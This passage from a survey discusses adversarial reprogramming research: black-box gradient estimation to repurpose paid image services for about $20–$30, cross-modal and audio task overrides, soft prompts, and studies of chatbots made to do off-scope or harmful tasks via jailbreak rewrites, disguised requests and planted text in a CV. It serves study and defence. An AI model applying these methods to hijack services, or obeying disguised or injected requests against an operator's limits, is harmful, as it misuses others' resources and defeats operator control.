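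The other factor, the number of pixels, had a modest effect. When Zheng and colleagues enlarged the program from 64 by 64 pixels to 224 by 224, which gave the attacker about fifteen times as many pixels, AlexNet's accuracy on MNIST rose from 76.5% to 90.1%. The network's initial accuracy on the new task, before the search for a program, made hardly any difference to the result. AlexNet's accuracy on the Chinese digits rose from 2.5% without a program, the lowest starting point of the fourteen combinations, to 97.2% with one.

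From these results, Zheng and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that reprogramming works when the network has learned a complicated function and the new task is simple. A network trained on a small, easy collection learns a simple function even if its architecture is large, which would explain why AlexNet did so much worse after training on Chinese digits than after training on ImageNet. The rule fits the table, but ImageNet also has 1,000 classes while the digit collections have ten, and they acknowledge that they haven't worked out how the number of classes affects the results.

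### Two theorems about small networks

Englert and Lazić proved that an attacker can reprogram certain random networks, and that a certain kind of training can prevent it. Their network takes *d* numbers as input, passes them through one layer of *k* ReLU units and adds up the results:

N(x) = a_1·ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_k·ReLU(w_k·x)

The answer is the sign of N(x). The attacker's task is to tell a fixed pattern of black and white pixels from its negative after each pixel has flipped with probability 1/2 − τ, so a smaller τ makes the task harder. A scale factor ρ sets the strength of the pattern.

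In the first theorem, the entries of each w_j are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and each a_j is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal chance. The network must be no wider than its input (k ≤ d). If k grows like d^η, with η at most 1, then ρ can grow no faster than some power of d below 1 − η/2. The difficulty 1/τ must grow with d, but no faster than some power of d below η/2. Under these conditions, if d is large enough, there is a program whose expected accuracy is as close to 100% as the attacker likes.

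The condition k ≤ d lets the attacker control every unit separately. When it holds, the k weight vectors are linearly independent with probability 1, so the attacker can solve k equations in d unknown pixel values to give each unit any constant offset. These offsets are enough to suppress the unhelpful units.

The second theorem concerns training on orthogonally separable data, where any two examples have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and an inner product of zero or less if they don't. Englert and Lazić assume training for unlimited time by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the exponential or logistic loss. At the start, |a_j| must equal the length of w_j and be greater than zero, and each class must have at least one unit with the matching sign that responds to an example from that class.

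Under these conditions every unit ends up pointing in one of two directions, v₊ for the positive class and v₋ for the negative, or fades to nothing. Apart from an overall scale, the trained network is

N(x) = ReLU(v₊·x) − ReLU(v₋·x)

This leaves the attacker very little to select from. Suppose the attacker's pattern for the positive class points away from v₊ − v₋, at an angle θ to it. If a program keeps both terms active, the output moves in the wrong direction as the input changes from one class to the other. If it silences one term, the output never changes sign. Whatever the program, accuracy is at most

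1/2 + 1/2·exp(−2dτ²cos²θ)

For a fixed angle, this approaches guessing as *d* grows, provided that 1/τ grows more slowly than √d.

The bound applies to half of all patterns for any one assignment of labels, provided the attacker chose the assignment in advance. An attacker who looks at the pattern first can swap the two labels, and the theorem does not cover that case.

We can conclude little about large networks from either theorem. Real image classifiers have dozens of layers and aren't trained indefinitely on orthogonally separable data. The theorems also assume that a single weighted sum can solve the attacker's task. The first theorem shows that a program exists, but its construction uses the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent, or an outsider who can only query the network, would find one. Despite the second theorem, ordinary training doesn't prevent reprogramming,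 since the 2018 attack worked on all six networks trained on ImageNet. Englert and Lazić list an experimental check on the effect of long training as future work.

### Where the computation happens

When reprogramming uses a fixed frame and a list of labels, the network must be doing the computation, because the frame is the same for every digit. A trained mapping, however, could do some of the computation itself. The output mapping that Li and colleagues derived for ten classes contains about 10,000 numbers, more than the 7,850 that a linear classifier needs to read MNIST digits straight from the pixels.

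Some simple controls can show who is doing the work:

- Train a linear model on the raw inputs. If it does as well as the whole system, the task didn't need the network.
- Replace the frozen weights with random ones and train the mappings again. The loss of accuracy is an estimate of what the original training contributed.
- Remove the frozen model, connect the input mapping directly to the output mapping and train again. If accuracy holds up, the mappings were sufficient.

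Researchers have argued over these controls most thoroughly in time-series forecasting, the prediction of future values of something like electricity use from past ones. Time-LLM describes its forecasting method as reprogramming a language model. The method cuts the series into short patches, and a trained attention layer expresses them in terms of the language model's word representations. The frozen model, LLaMA, processes these together with some descriptive statistics, and a trained linear layer turns its output into a forecast. The two trained layers can therefore learn a good deal about the series by themselves.

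Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, removed LLaMA from Time-LLM or replaced it with one small trainable layer, either an attention layer or a transformer block. On thirteen time series datasets and two error measures, the best of these three versions beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons. Training on weather data took 3,003 minutes with LLaMA and about two minutes without it.

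The count of 26 out of 26 slightly overstates how well the smaller versions did, because Time-LLM had to beat all three at once. Simply removing the language model gave a lower error in 16 comparisons, a higher error in nine and the same error in one. Tan and colleagues also got worse results from Time-LLM than its makers had published. The published squared errors are lower than those of the best smaller version on six of the eight datasets for which both exist, though figures from separate set-ups are only roughly comparable. Even so, a model with billions of parameters should make a much clearer difference if it does most of the forecasting.

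They tried random weights on CALF, a related system that uses the older language model GPT-2. With the language model frozen, the pretrained weights gave lower errors than random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, but only by about 3% or less. When they also trained the language model, the version that started from random weights had the lowest error most often.

Later work has challenged the conditions of these tests. *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (2025) argues that small datasets can't adequately test a frozen model, because they give the new input and output parts too little data to learn from. In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained on 55 datasets together and held out another seven for testing. With GPT-2 frozen, the pretrained version had the lowest error on six of ten familiar datasets and six of the seven held-out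 ones. It had lower error than a frozen GPT-2 with random weights on all seventeen.

But the frozen random GPT-2 was also worse than no GPT-2 on all seventeen. A random model can scramble information that the mappings would have used well on their own, so beating it doesn't prove that the pretrained model contributes anything. Removing GPT-2 is a stricter test, and doing so gave a lower error than pretrained GPT-2 on four of the familiar collections and one of the unfamiliar ones.

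Other results from 2026 are also divided. *Discrete Prototypical Memories for Federated Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that replacing a frozen GPT-2 with small trainable layers lowered the error in 20 of 28 cases. In *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026), pretrained GPT-2 generally did better on chaotic systems than a randomly initialised transformer of the same depth and width, but larger language models brought no consistent improvement. The comparison in *LLMODE* (2026) suggests that pretraining matters most when a system must forecast for regions absent from its training data, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues' results on unfamiliar collections.

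*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, calls the evidence mixed and says a fair test must keep the encoders, preprocessing and tuning effort the same when the language model is removed. Otherwise the experiment compares two different systems. On present evidence, the mappings account for most of the performance when the training and test data come from the same small collection, and the frozen model contributes more when the data are unfamiliar. An attacker has little reason to steal computing in the first situation, since a small model on a laptop would be enough.

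### Randomising the model

If reprogramming depends on one pattern suiting a fixed set of weights, an operator could try varying the weights. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) divides a network into blocks and gives each block several parallel channels with the same structure but different weights. For each input, a random switch picks one channel per block. Two blocks with thirty channels each give 900 possible paths.

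Every path has to work for legitimate users, so Wang and colleagues train the channels of the first block as parts of separate complete networks, fix their weights, and then train the second block while the first switches between its channels at random. A query uses only one path, so it takes about as much computing as before, but the operator has to train and store all the channels.

The idea rests on their finding that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights have different weak spots. An attacker would therefore need a pattern that works on all or most of the paths. In the first-order account, the gradient would then be averaged over paths as well as items, and disagreement between the paths would make that average smaller. With thirty channels per block, 69.7% of attacks using a standard method of making adversarial examples failed, compared with 29.2% against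 the undefended network.

Wang and colleagues report that switching also works against reprogramming and present it as the first defence to do so. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) points out that Wang and colleagues tested it only against white-box attackers. An attacker without white-box access has to estimate gradients from the model's answers. Switching would make those estimates noisier, which might strengthen the defence, but the attacker could reduce the noise by sending more queries and averaging the results.

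## Reprogramming through queries, text and other media

An attacker who cannot read a model's parameters can still search for an adversarial program by making small changes to the program and measuring how the model's scores change. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) developed this into a working method, black-box adversarial reprogramming, and tried it on two commercial image services. Other researchers have applied reprogramming to text, DNA sequences and speech, though mostly with white-box access.

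### Estimating the gradient from the model's answers

The program is the same kind of frame as in 2018, with adjustable numbers *W*, and the loss f(W) again grows as the model's scores move away from the wanted labels. The attacker picks a random direction U of length 1, shifts *W* a small distance β along it, and queries the model again. The change in loss divided by β is the slope in that direction. Multiplying U by this slope gives a rough guess at the gradient, and averaging over q random directions improves it:

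estimate = (d/q) · Σ U_j · ( f(W + βU_j) − f(W) ) / β

Here *d* is the number of adjustable values. The factor *d* is needed because a single random direction recovers, on average, only 1/*d* of the gradient. The attacker then adjusts *W* as in ordinary gradient descent.

Each practice item needs one query with the current program and q queries with shifted ones, or q + 1 per step. The whole search takes

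steps × items per step × (q + 1)

queries. Tsai and colleagues used 20 items per step, so q = 25 means 520 queries for every adjustment of the frame.

Each gradient estimate is poor because it uses few random directions to explore a very large space. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels inside an image of 299 by 299 leaves about d = 148,000 values in the frame. With q = 25 random directions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/d), or 0.013, so the two are almost perpendicular. The search can still work because the random errors partly cancel over many steps, while the small correct part adds up. In Tsai and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with q and then levelled off.

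They also changed the output mapping by assigning several of the model's labels to each of the attacker's classes and averaging those labels' scores. Choosing labels that the model already tended to give to inputs from each class, instead of random ones, raised accuracy by roughly three to five points.

### Medical images and the commonest class

Tsai and colleagues first tested the method on ImageNet classifiers that they ran themselves, using only the models' scores. They chose medical tasks because labelled medical images are scarce. These are the results for ResNet 50, next to those for the same architecture trained or fine-tuned on the medical images:

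| Task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | White-box program | Black-box program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, from brain scans (2 classes) | 51.55% | 52.88% | 72.99% | 70.33% |
| Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease (5 classes) | 73.44% | 76.63% | 80.48% | 79.33% |
| Skin lesions (7 classes) | 72.10% | 76.90% | 82.05% | 81.71% |

Medical datasets often contain far more examples of one class than of the others, so the higher accuracies in the last two rows may not mean better performance than in the first. A model that always gives the most common answer has an accuracy equal to that answer's share of the test set, so that share is the right baseline.

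In the autism data, 531 of 1,034 people do not have the diagnosis, so always answering "no autism" would give a baseline accuracy of 51.4%. The black-box program's accuracy is 19 points higher. It classified 69.9% of the people with autism and 72.7% of the others correctly, so it wasn't just repeating one answer. The networks trained or fine-tuned on the scans barely beat the baseline, though the better of two published methods reached 69.4%.

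In the skin-lesion dataset, about 70% of the 10,015 images belong to one class. Tsai and colleagues balanced the classes in the training set but do not describe doing so for the 780 test images. If the test set kept the original proportions, the black-box program was about 12 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common class. Its lead over random guessing among the seven classes would be 67 points.

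The retinopathy result is the hardest to interpret, because Tsai and colleagues don't say what share of their 2,400 test images belongs to each class. The images come from a public Kaggle competition, and about 73% of its 35,126 labelled images show no retinopathy. If the test set is similar, the black-box program for ResNet 50 was about six points more accurate than a constant answer of "no retinopathy", and the one for another network, DenseNet 121, was no more accurate, at 72.33%. Separate accuracies for each class would show whether the programs do better than that constant answer, but the paper reports them only for autism.

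In their 2022 paper on detection, Zheng and colleagues repeated the retinopathy and skin-lesion experiments. On three networks, black-box programs reached 77.5% to 79.7%, between 0.6 and 1.8 points below white-box ones. With half as many training images, the gap grew to as much as 5.75 points. They list 134,400 queries for retinopathy at q = 55, which equals 2,400 × 56. But they describe ten passes through 3,000 training images, which takes 1.68 million queries by the formula above, so the listed totals may be considerably too low.

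### Two commercial services

Tsai and colleagues then reprogrammed models that they could access only through paid services. Clarifai offered one model that sorts pictures into five moderation categories, such as "gore" and "safe", and another that only classifies pictures as safe for work or not. Microsoft Custom Vision lets customers train a model on their own pictures but not see its internals. The researchers used it to build a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, which they then reprogrammed.

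| Reprogrammed model | Attacker's task | Queries | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, moderation | Autism | 23,800 | 67.32% | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, safe for work | Autism | 24,000 | 65.70% | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Retinopathy | 26,400 | 72.75% | $31.68 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10,230 | 67.80% | $20.46 |

The paper's headline figure of less than $24 is therefore correct for autism but not for retinopathy. (Its text gives the Microsoft accuracy as 69.15%, which does not match its table.) The autism test set contained only 104 people, so the margin of error is about nine points either way, but even the lowest of the three results is well above 51%. The retinopathy result is probably no better than giving the same answer every time, so it is weak evidence that Clarifai's model learned to grade eye disease.

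The searches cost little because they were short. The 10,230 queries to Microsoft's service amount to 11 for each of 930 training items, or a single pass through the data in about 46 steps. A search with q = 1 cost even less, $3.72, but the resulting program scored 48.15%, no better than guessing.

After the search, each new brain scan takes one more query, which costs a tenth to a fifth of a cent. The researchers paid for all of their queries, and an attacker who pays the listed price isn't stealing computing, because theft requires access that is free, stolen or charged to somebody else. A paying attacker can still use a service for work that its terms forbid, which is the other danger Elsayed and colleagues named.

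### Weaker results on newer models

The method has done much worse on a large multimodal model, which accepts pictures and text. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested it on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on a Clarifai model, and on LLaVA, an open multimodal model. The task was to sort satellite images into ten types of land, with 16 labelled examples of each. The paper also tested BlackVIP, a later black-box method that computes a separate pattern for each image. The costs include the search and the test queries.

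| Model | No program | Tsai and colleagues' method | BlackVIP | Local method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 59.1% ($72.20) | 60.1% ($101.00) | 87.2% ($0.30) |
| Clarifai | Not applicable | 68.1% ($48.10) | 72.1% ($67.30) | 83.2% ($0.20) |
| LLaVA | 40.1% | 34.1% | 39.4% | 73.1% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o result to the model's low sensitivity to small, noisy changes in a picture. If shifting the program hardly changes the loss, the estimated gradient is mostly noise. A program may still exist. On LLaVA, where they could calculate exact gradients, a program reached 91.3%, so the black-box search had missed a very good solution. Making the same comparison for GPT-4o would require OpenAI's parameters.

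The searches also did badly on an ordinary image classifier. Over ten image collections, Tsai and colleagues' method averaged 20.4% on a vision transformer, compared with 56.8% for a white-box program. The gap on the medical tasks was at most three points, probably in part because two of those tasks had baselines too high to leave much room for one. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran the older ones with their recommended settings, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

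Their own method, in the last column, sends each training image to the service once. It trains a small layer on top of a freely available network to imitate the service's answers, then computes a pattern for that local network with exact gradients. It doesn't use the service after that, so it is closer to model extraction than to reprogramming the service. In a separate test with CLIP as the service, the local network reached 85.7% after imitating CLIP and 80.1% with ordinary local training alone, so an attacker could get most of that performance without using the service.

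### Replacing words instead of adding pixels

For text, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* uses a learned substitution instead of an added pattern. The program replaces each token (a word or a character) of the attacker's text with a token from the target model's vocabulary, and chooses it by looking at the original token and two neighbours on each side. The score of a replacement s at position i is

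score(i, s) = θ₋₂[t_{i−2}, s] + θ₋₁[t_{i−1}, s] + θ₀[t_i, s] + θ₁[t_{i+1}, s] + θ₂[t_{i+2}, s]

where t is the attacker's text and each θ is a table of adjustable numbers. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the replacement from them.

Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so gradients can't pass through it. With white-box access, the researchers used a relaxation called Gumbel-Softmax, which feeds the model a weighted mixture of tokens. They gradually sharpened the mixture during training until it was nearly a single token.

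With black-box access, they used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. The program draws a whole replacement text, submits it and gets a reward of +1 if the returned label is right or −1 if it is wrong. Training makes the chosen tokens more likely after +1 and less likely after −1. The attacker needs only the winning label, whereas Tsai and colleagues needed scores. However, the attacker must know the model's vocabulary, and the researchers found that the method took careful tuning.

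They tested five pairings of original and new task on each of three kinds of network, which makes fifteen cases. As a control, they trained a one-layer classifier that looks at five tokens at a time, like the program:

| Attacker's task | White-box | Black-box | White-box, untrained networks | One-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of surnames (5 classes) | 97.0–99.7% | 81.0–93.5% | 44.3–93.1% | 71.5% |
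| Type of question (6 classes) | 95.2–97.6% | 68.6–95.0% | 28.2–80.0% | 83.8% |
| Sentiment of Arabic tweets (2 classes) | 83.5–88.3% | 73.5–84.0% | 50.0–84.3% | 74.8% |

All the white-box programs outperformed the one-layer classifier, but three of the fifteen black-box programs did worse. The researchers conclude that the programs exploit what the target models had learned.

The target models probably contribute, but the substitution itself may do a good part of the classification. The program that fits Arabic tweets to a classifier of film reviews has about 48 million adjustable numbers (5 × 955 × 10,000), so the one-layer classifier is a weak baseline. The published examples also suggest that the substitution does some of the classifying. To classify surnames with a model trained on types of question, the program turned "Henriques" into a string of words that includes "Who" twice. The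 model answered "human", which stood for Portuguese. The program had apparently learned which letter groups are typical of Portuguese names and replaced them with words that lead the model to answer "human". The model still had to combine these clues from the whole string.

### Text and DNA as pictures

The attacker's data can be of a different kind from the model's usual input. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) used image classifiers to classify text and DNA sequences. Their program assigns each word or DNA base a fixed square of coloured pixels and lays the squares out in order in an image. An image of 384 by 384 pixels holds 576 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They found the colours by gradient descent with white-box access, but using the finished program requires only the classifier's top label.

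The table compares EfficientNet-B4, one of the four networks, with two simpler methods for each task. One counts words or bases (or short runs of them), and the other trains a small recurrent network on the raw sequences.

| Task | Counting | Small recurrent network | Reprogrammed EfficientNet-B4 | Same, with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, sentiment | 92.93% | 95.94% | 93.47% | 52.97% |
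| Film reviews, sentiment | 88.52% | 89.43% | 87.26% | 50.26% |
| News topics | 90.92% | 91.45% | 90.46% | 24.87% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 97.16% | 97.78% | 96.77% | 19.61% |
| Splice junctions in DNA | 72.24% | 93.26% | 92.04% | 50.20% |
| DNA that wraps around a protein | 78.89% | 86.84% | 80.16% | 51.17% |

On the four text tasks, the reprogrammed classifier did about as well as counting words. The splice-junction task is better evidence, because there the reprogrammed classifier beat counting by 20 points. Splice junctions are the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and those they cut out, and finding them depends on the order of the bases. But good results don't always depend on training on photographs. An Inception V3 with random weights also reached 91.22% on splice junctions, and an untrained vision transformer did best of all the networks tested on film reviews.

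Neekhara and colleagues also hid the squares in an ordinary photograph by limiting the change in any pixel to 10% of its range. EfficientNet-B4 still classified 91.55% of the splice sequences correctly, but its accuracy on encyclopedia topics fell to 79.53%.

Attackers would save little computation this way. Encoding a sequence of 500 tokens took 7.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The small recurrent network took 161.5 milliseconds to classify it, but was more accurate on all six tasks. The experiment matters more for showing that the form of the input doesn't limit what an attacker can make a model compute.

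### A sound that changes the task

Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI, can either transcribe a recording or translate it into English. The operator selects the task with a marker in the model's text input, which users can't access. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, computed a short sound that overrides this setting when an attacker plays it before any recording.

They used the public parameters of a medium-sized version of Whisper. First they ran the model in translation mode and kept its translations, so they didn't need any human ones. Then they adjusted the sound to make those translations as likely as possible in transcription mode, over a whole training set of recordings.

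For French recordings, a 5.12-second sound with almost no limit on loudness made Whisper produce output that a language detector rated as English with an average probability of 98.2%. The translations were about as good as those from the real translation mode, scoring 17.5 against 17.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The German translations were worse than those from the real mode, scoring 13.0 against 18.9. With a much quieter 0.64-second sound, the average probability of English for French recordings was 42.9%. These averages combine two outcomes, because Whisper either switched completely to English or kept transcribing in French.

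Like the image frames, the attack uses one fixed program and doesn't change the model's parameters. But Whisper had learned to translate in training, and Raina and Gales state that the attacker can only choose among tasks the model has already learned. The sound makes Whisper do a task it was trained for but not deployed for, much like the request for Python code sent to a shop's chatbot.

### The same method in the owner's hands

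Many people who compute such programs own the model they are adapting or have permission to use it. In *WARP*, Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021) present their method for adapting language models as a form of adversarial reprogramming. They started with RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks in text, and inserted up to 20 adjustable vectors around the user's sentence. A language model represents every word as a vector, but these vectors need not correspond to any word. Engineers call such a set a soft prompt.

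RoBERTa then fills in a blank, and the answer is the class whose own adjustable vector best matches its output. If P is the set of prompt vectors and V the set of class vectors, training looks for the P and V that minimise

−log p( y | x, P, V )

over labelled examples (x, y), with all of RoBERTa's parameters fixed. This is the loss for the 2018 frame without its penalty on large values, except that the prompt vectors replace the pixels and the learned class vectors replace the fixed list of labels.

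On GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, WARP scored 81.6 while training fewer than 25,000 parameters per task. Retraining all 355 million parameters of RoBERTa gave 88.1. Because WARP trains so few parameters, an owner can keep one copy of a large model and store a small file for each task. Much of WARP's performance comes from the soft prompt. On the development data, adding 20 prompt vectors to the class vectors raised the average score from 72.4 to 84.8.

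Hambardzumyan and colleagues find it less surprising that reprogramming works for language than for images. A language model's instructions and data have the same form, and many tasks can be written as text with a blank to fill in, whereas it isn't obvious why a network trained on photographs should recognise digits inside a coloured frame.

Ye and colleagues describe the wider change as a shift from vulnerability to adaptation. The sensitivity to inputs that lets an attacker cause errors also lets an engineer steer a fixed model towards a useful task. The number of values to train depends mainly on the size of the task's inputs and outputs, not the size of the model, so the method is attractive to people who lack the resources to retrain a large network.

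Only authorisation separates these uses from an attack. Tsai and colleagues offered black-box reprogramming as an affordable way to classify scarce medical images. Two years later, Zheng and colleagues applied the same algorithm to two of the same medical tasks to illustrate the theft of computing resources. The queries in the two papers would look much alike to a service provider. A provider that notices such queries has found someone adapting its model, but it can tell whether this is an attack only from the terms of use and the customer's permissions.

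## Language-model applications used for other work

A customer can often get a furniture shop's chatbot to write Python just by asking, because the model can already program and the shop's system prompt only makes it less likely to do so. The customer doesn't need a computed pattern, thousands of queries or the model's parameters.

The application joins the system prompt and the customer's message into one text, which the model continues. Training gives the system prompt more weight, but no separate mechanism enforces its instructions. In the notation for reprogramming, *h_in* is the request, perhaps with a persuasive sentence in front, and *h_out* leaves the reply unchanged because the customer can use the text directly.

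The developer therefore has to restrict the model's abilities instead of building them, as Zhang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Jailbreak*. That is hard because the developer of a translation tool, for example, can describe what it should do in one sentence but can't list everything else the underlying model can do. In early 2025 the Chinese social network Rednote quickly added a language-model translator for Americans arriving from TikTok, and users soon got it to do other tasks.

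### A boundary that needs a threshold

Under Zhang and colleagues' definition of capability space, an application should have a probability above zero of completing each task in its intended set *T*, and that probability should go to zero for every other task. The boundary between intended and other tasks can fail in three ways. In a capability downgrade, some input makes the application get one of its intended tasks wrong, as when a model that audits employees' transactions approves a fraudulent one. In a capability upgrade, the application completes a task that belongs to another type of application. In a capability jailbreak, the application can complete any task outside *T*, including harmful ones, if given a suitable input.

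Taken literally, "above zero" admits almost any task. A language model gives every fragment of text in its vocabulary a nonzero probability of coming next. Unless the operator's settings discard unlikely fragments, any finite text could appear, including a correct sorting function from a furniture chatbot. For the same reason, the probability for tasks outside *T* never reaches 0. All applications of one model would then have the same capability space, whatever their system prompts.

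A usable definition needs thresholds. Let p(a, t) be the probability that the reply to input *a* completes task *t*. The developer could ask for

p(a, t) ≥ 1 − ε  for ordinary requests within T

p(a, t) ≤ δ  for every input a user can send and every task outside T

with ε and δ both small. How small δ has to be depends on how often a user can try. Over *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success can be as high as 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ at 5% and twenty attempts, that is 64%. Tests can also only refute the second condition, because nobody can try every input.

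### Tests on 199 popular applications

Zhang and colleagues catalogued 807,207 applications in 2024: 576,952 in OpenAI's GPT Store, 187,115 on ByteDance's Coze, 22,638 on Baidu's AgentBuilder and 20,502 on Poe. For most of these they collected only names, descriptions and similar data. They could read system prompts only on AgentBuilder, where 43.41% of the prompts set no capability limits. That share comes from one Chinese platform and may differ in the GPT Store.

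They then tested the 50 most popular applications on each platform, except one that was no longer available. They had sorted all applications into 20 categories, such as education and weather. For each category, they chose five sample questions that applications display to new users and five tasks that GPT-4o had written to fall outside an application's scope. They added ten common-knowledge questions, such as how many seasons a year has. For harmful tasks, they used both plain requests and versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques.

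GPT-4o also judged whether each reply completed its task. Three volunteers checked 300 of these judgements and found 283 correct. Most errors involved images, because GPT-4o read only text and sometimes counted a description of an image as the image itself.

| Applications | GPT Store | Coze | AgentBuilder | Poe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 199 |
| Answered common questions | 50 | 46 | 42 | 34 | 172 |
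| Did tasks from 15 or more categories | 49 | 35 | 33 | 27 | 144 |
| Did a harmful task when asked plainly | 0 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Did a harmful task after rewriting | 46 | 47 | 47 | 38 | 178 |

The better figure for out-of-scope use is 144 of 199 applications (72.36%). The study's headline figure of 178 affected applications (89.45%) comes from the last row, which counts applications that completed at least one harmful task, in most cases only after rewriting.

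The counts don't follow the definitions closely. By definition, doing a single task from another category is a capability upgrade, but the researchers counted an application only if it covered 15 categories. A capability jailbreak should make the application do every task, but they counted any application that did one harmful task. They also repeated harmful requests that an application refused, and counted it as defended only if it refused all three times. An application that complies with a request one time in five would fail that test almost half the time.

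A more basic problem with the figure of 144 is that the researchers inferred each application's purpose from its category. A developer who files an application under education may be happy for it to discuss the weather, and some developers who set no limits presumably didn't want any.

The 27 applications that failed the common questions are informative, because they also rarely did anything outside their category. One answered only messages that mentioned road trips. Another led every user through the same ten questions of an IQ test, and a third drew a picture whatever the message said. The IQ test and the picture generator resemble ordinary software, in which code fixes what can go in or come out. Checks on the topic of a message were less dependable, since they relied on the language model itself and users could talk their way round them. (A separate off-topic classifier is another option.)

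An application's tools, as well as its prompt, affect how well it can do other work. Applications in the GPT Store had web search and image generation switched on by default, and they did far better on weather and image tasks than applications elsewhere. On AgentBuilder, an application for divorce advice had a map tool. Zhang and colleagues judged that 117 of the 258 applications with that tool did not need it.

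To test whether clearer limits help, they built two applications on each platform from one public prompt that had no restrictions. One application used the prompt unchanged, and the other added explicit limits modelled on a well-written prompt. Over five repetitions, the limits reduced the number of out-of-scope task types that the applications completed by between 5.3% and 80%, depending on the platform and the model. On AgentBuilder the number fell from 15 of 21 to 3. The same wording had much less effect on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model available through Poe, so a developer has to test a restriction again after changing the model. The experiment used only one pair of prompts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

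A system prompt can also remove restrictions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of the 17 applications that did harmful tasks on a plain request had instructions such as never to refuse a user. They added a similar instruction to an application of their own and saw the same effect.

The capability-downgrade tests used six open models instead of live applications. Misleading text in the material given to the models turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 24% to 36% of 2,790 cases. In one case, a few planted sentences got an unqualified candidate's CV past a screening model.

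### Refusing what is off topic

The tests on live applications do not show whether a model reliably keeps to limits that the developer has stated clearly. In *OFFTOPICEVAL*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 detailed system prompts for assistants such as a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do, warns it about attempts to override the rules and supplies a standard refusal.

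Every assistant then received three kinds of request in English, Chinese and Hindi:

- 50 questions within its scope, which a model wrote and three people checked;
- 3,351 questions outside it, from a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions;
- the same 3,351 questions, which another model had rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job.

One disguised question was a request to classify a customer's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit. The actual task was to write 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction. The rewriting model was also told to include reasons why the assistant must not refuse, so the results reflect both the disguise and the pressure not to refuse.

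These are some of the results in English:

| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Off-topic requests refused | Disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
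| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

On average, Llama-3.3, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 (235B) missed 12% of the plain off-topic questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 70.72%, but that is the increase in percentage points.) Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, answered nearly all the plain questions and refused most of the disguised ones, perhaps because their elaborate wording looked suspicious.

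Lei and colleagues combine the columns into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. An assistant that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored above 97, and GPT-5 scored 89. All three date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to the models that operators rent now. Models with high scores could still be made to do other work. With a further, unpublished disguise, the researchers got Claude Opus 4.1, which was supposed to be booking medical appointments, to add two numbers in Python, JavaScript and Java. They also got GPT-5 to answer a coding question.

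The benchmark is partly artificial, because few people would steal computing to answer short exam questions. The disguise also reduces accuracy. Five open models scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower on the bank helper's version of the questions than on the original wording. Someone who wants working code may therefore prefer an application that answers plain requests.

A longer system prompt helped with plain requests. Llama-3.3 refused 18.4% of them with only the first of the prompt's eight parts, 84.6% with six parts and 70.7% with all eight. Llama-3.3 never refused more than 5% of disguised requests. For Mistral, the full prompt raised refusals of disguised requests from 6.8% to 76.6%, but acceptance of legitimate requests fell from 90.6% to 71.7%.

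Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes models easier to mislead, but their results are mixed. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 refused 96.5% of plain off-topic questions with reasoning off and 37.9% with it on. But the 30-billion-parameter model refused more with reasoning, going from 81.9% to 99.5% on plain off-topic questions and from 24.0% to 93.1% on disguised ones. The 4-billion-parameter model also improved on both. The 30- and 4-billion-parameter models have separately released reasoning versions, whereas the others switch reasoning on and off within one model, so the difference may come from how the developers trained them.

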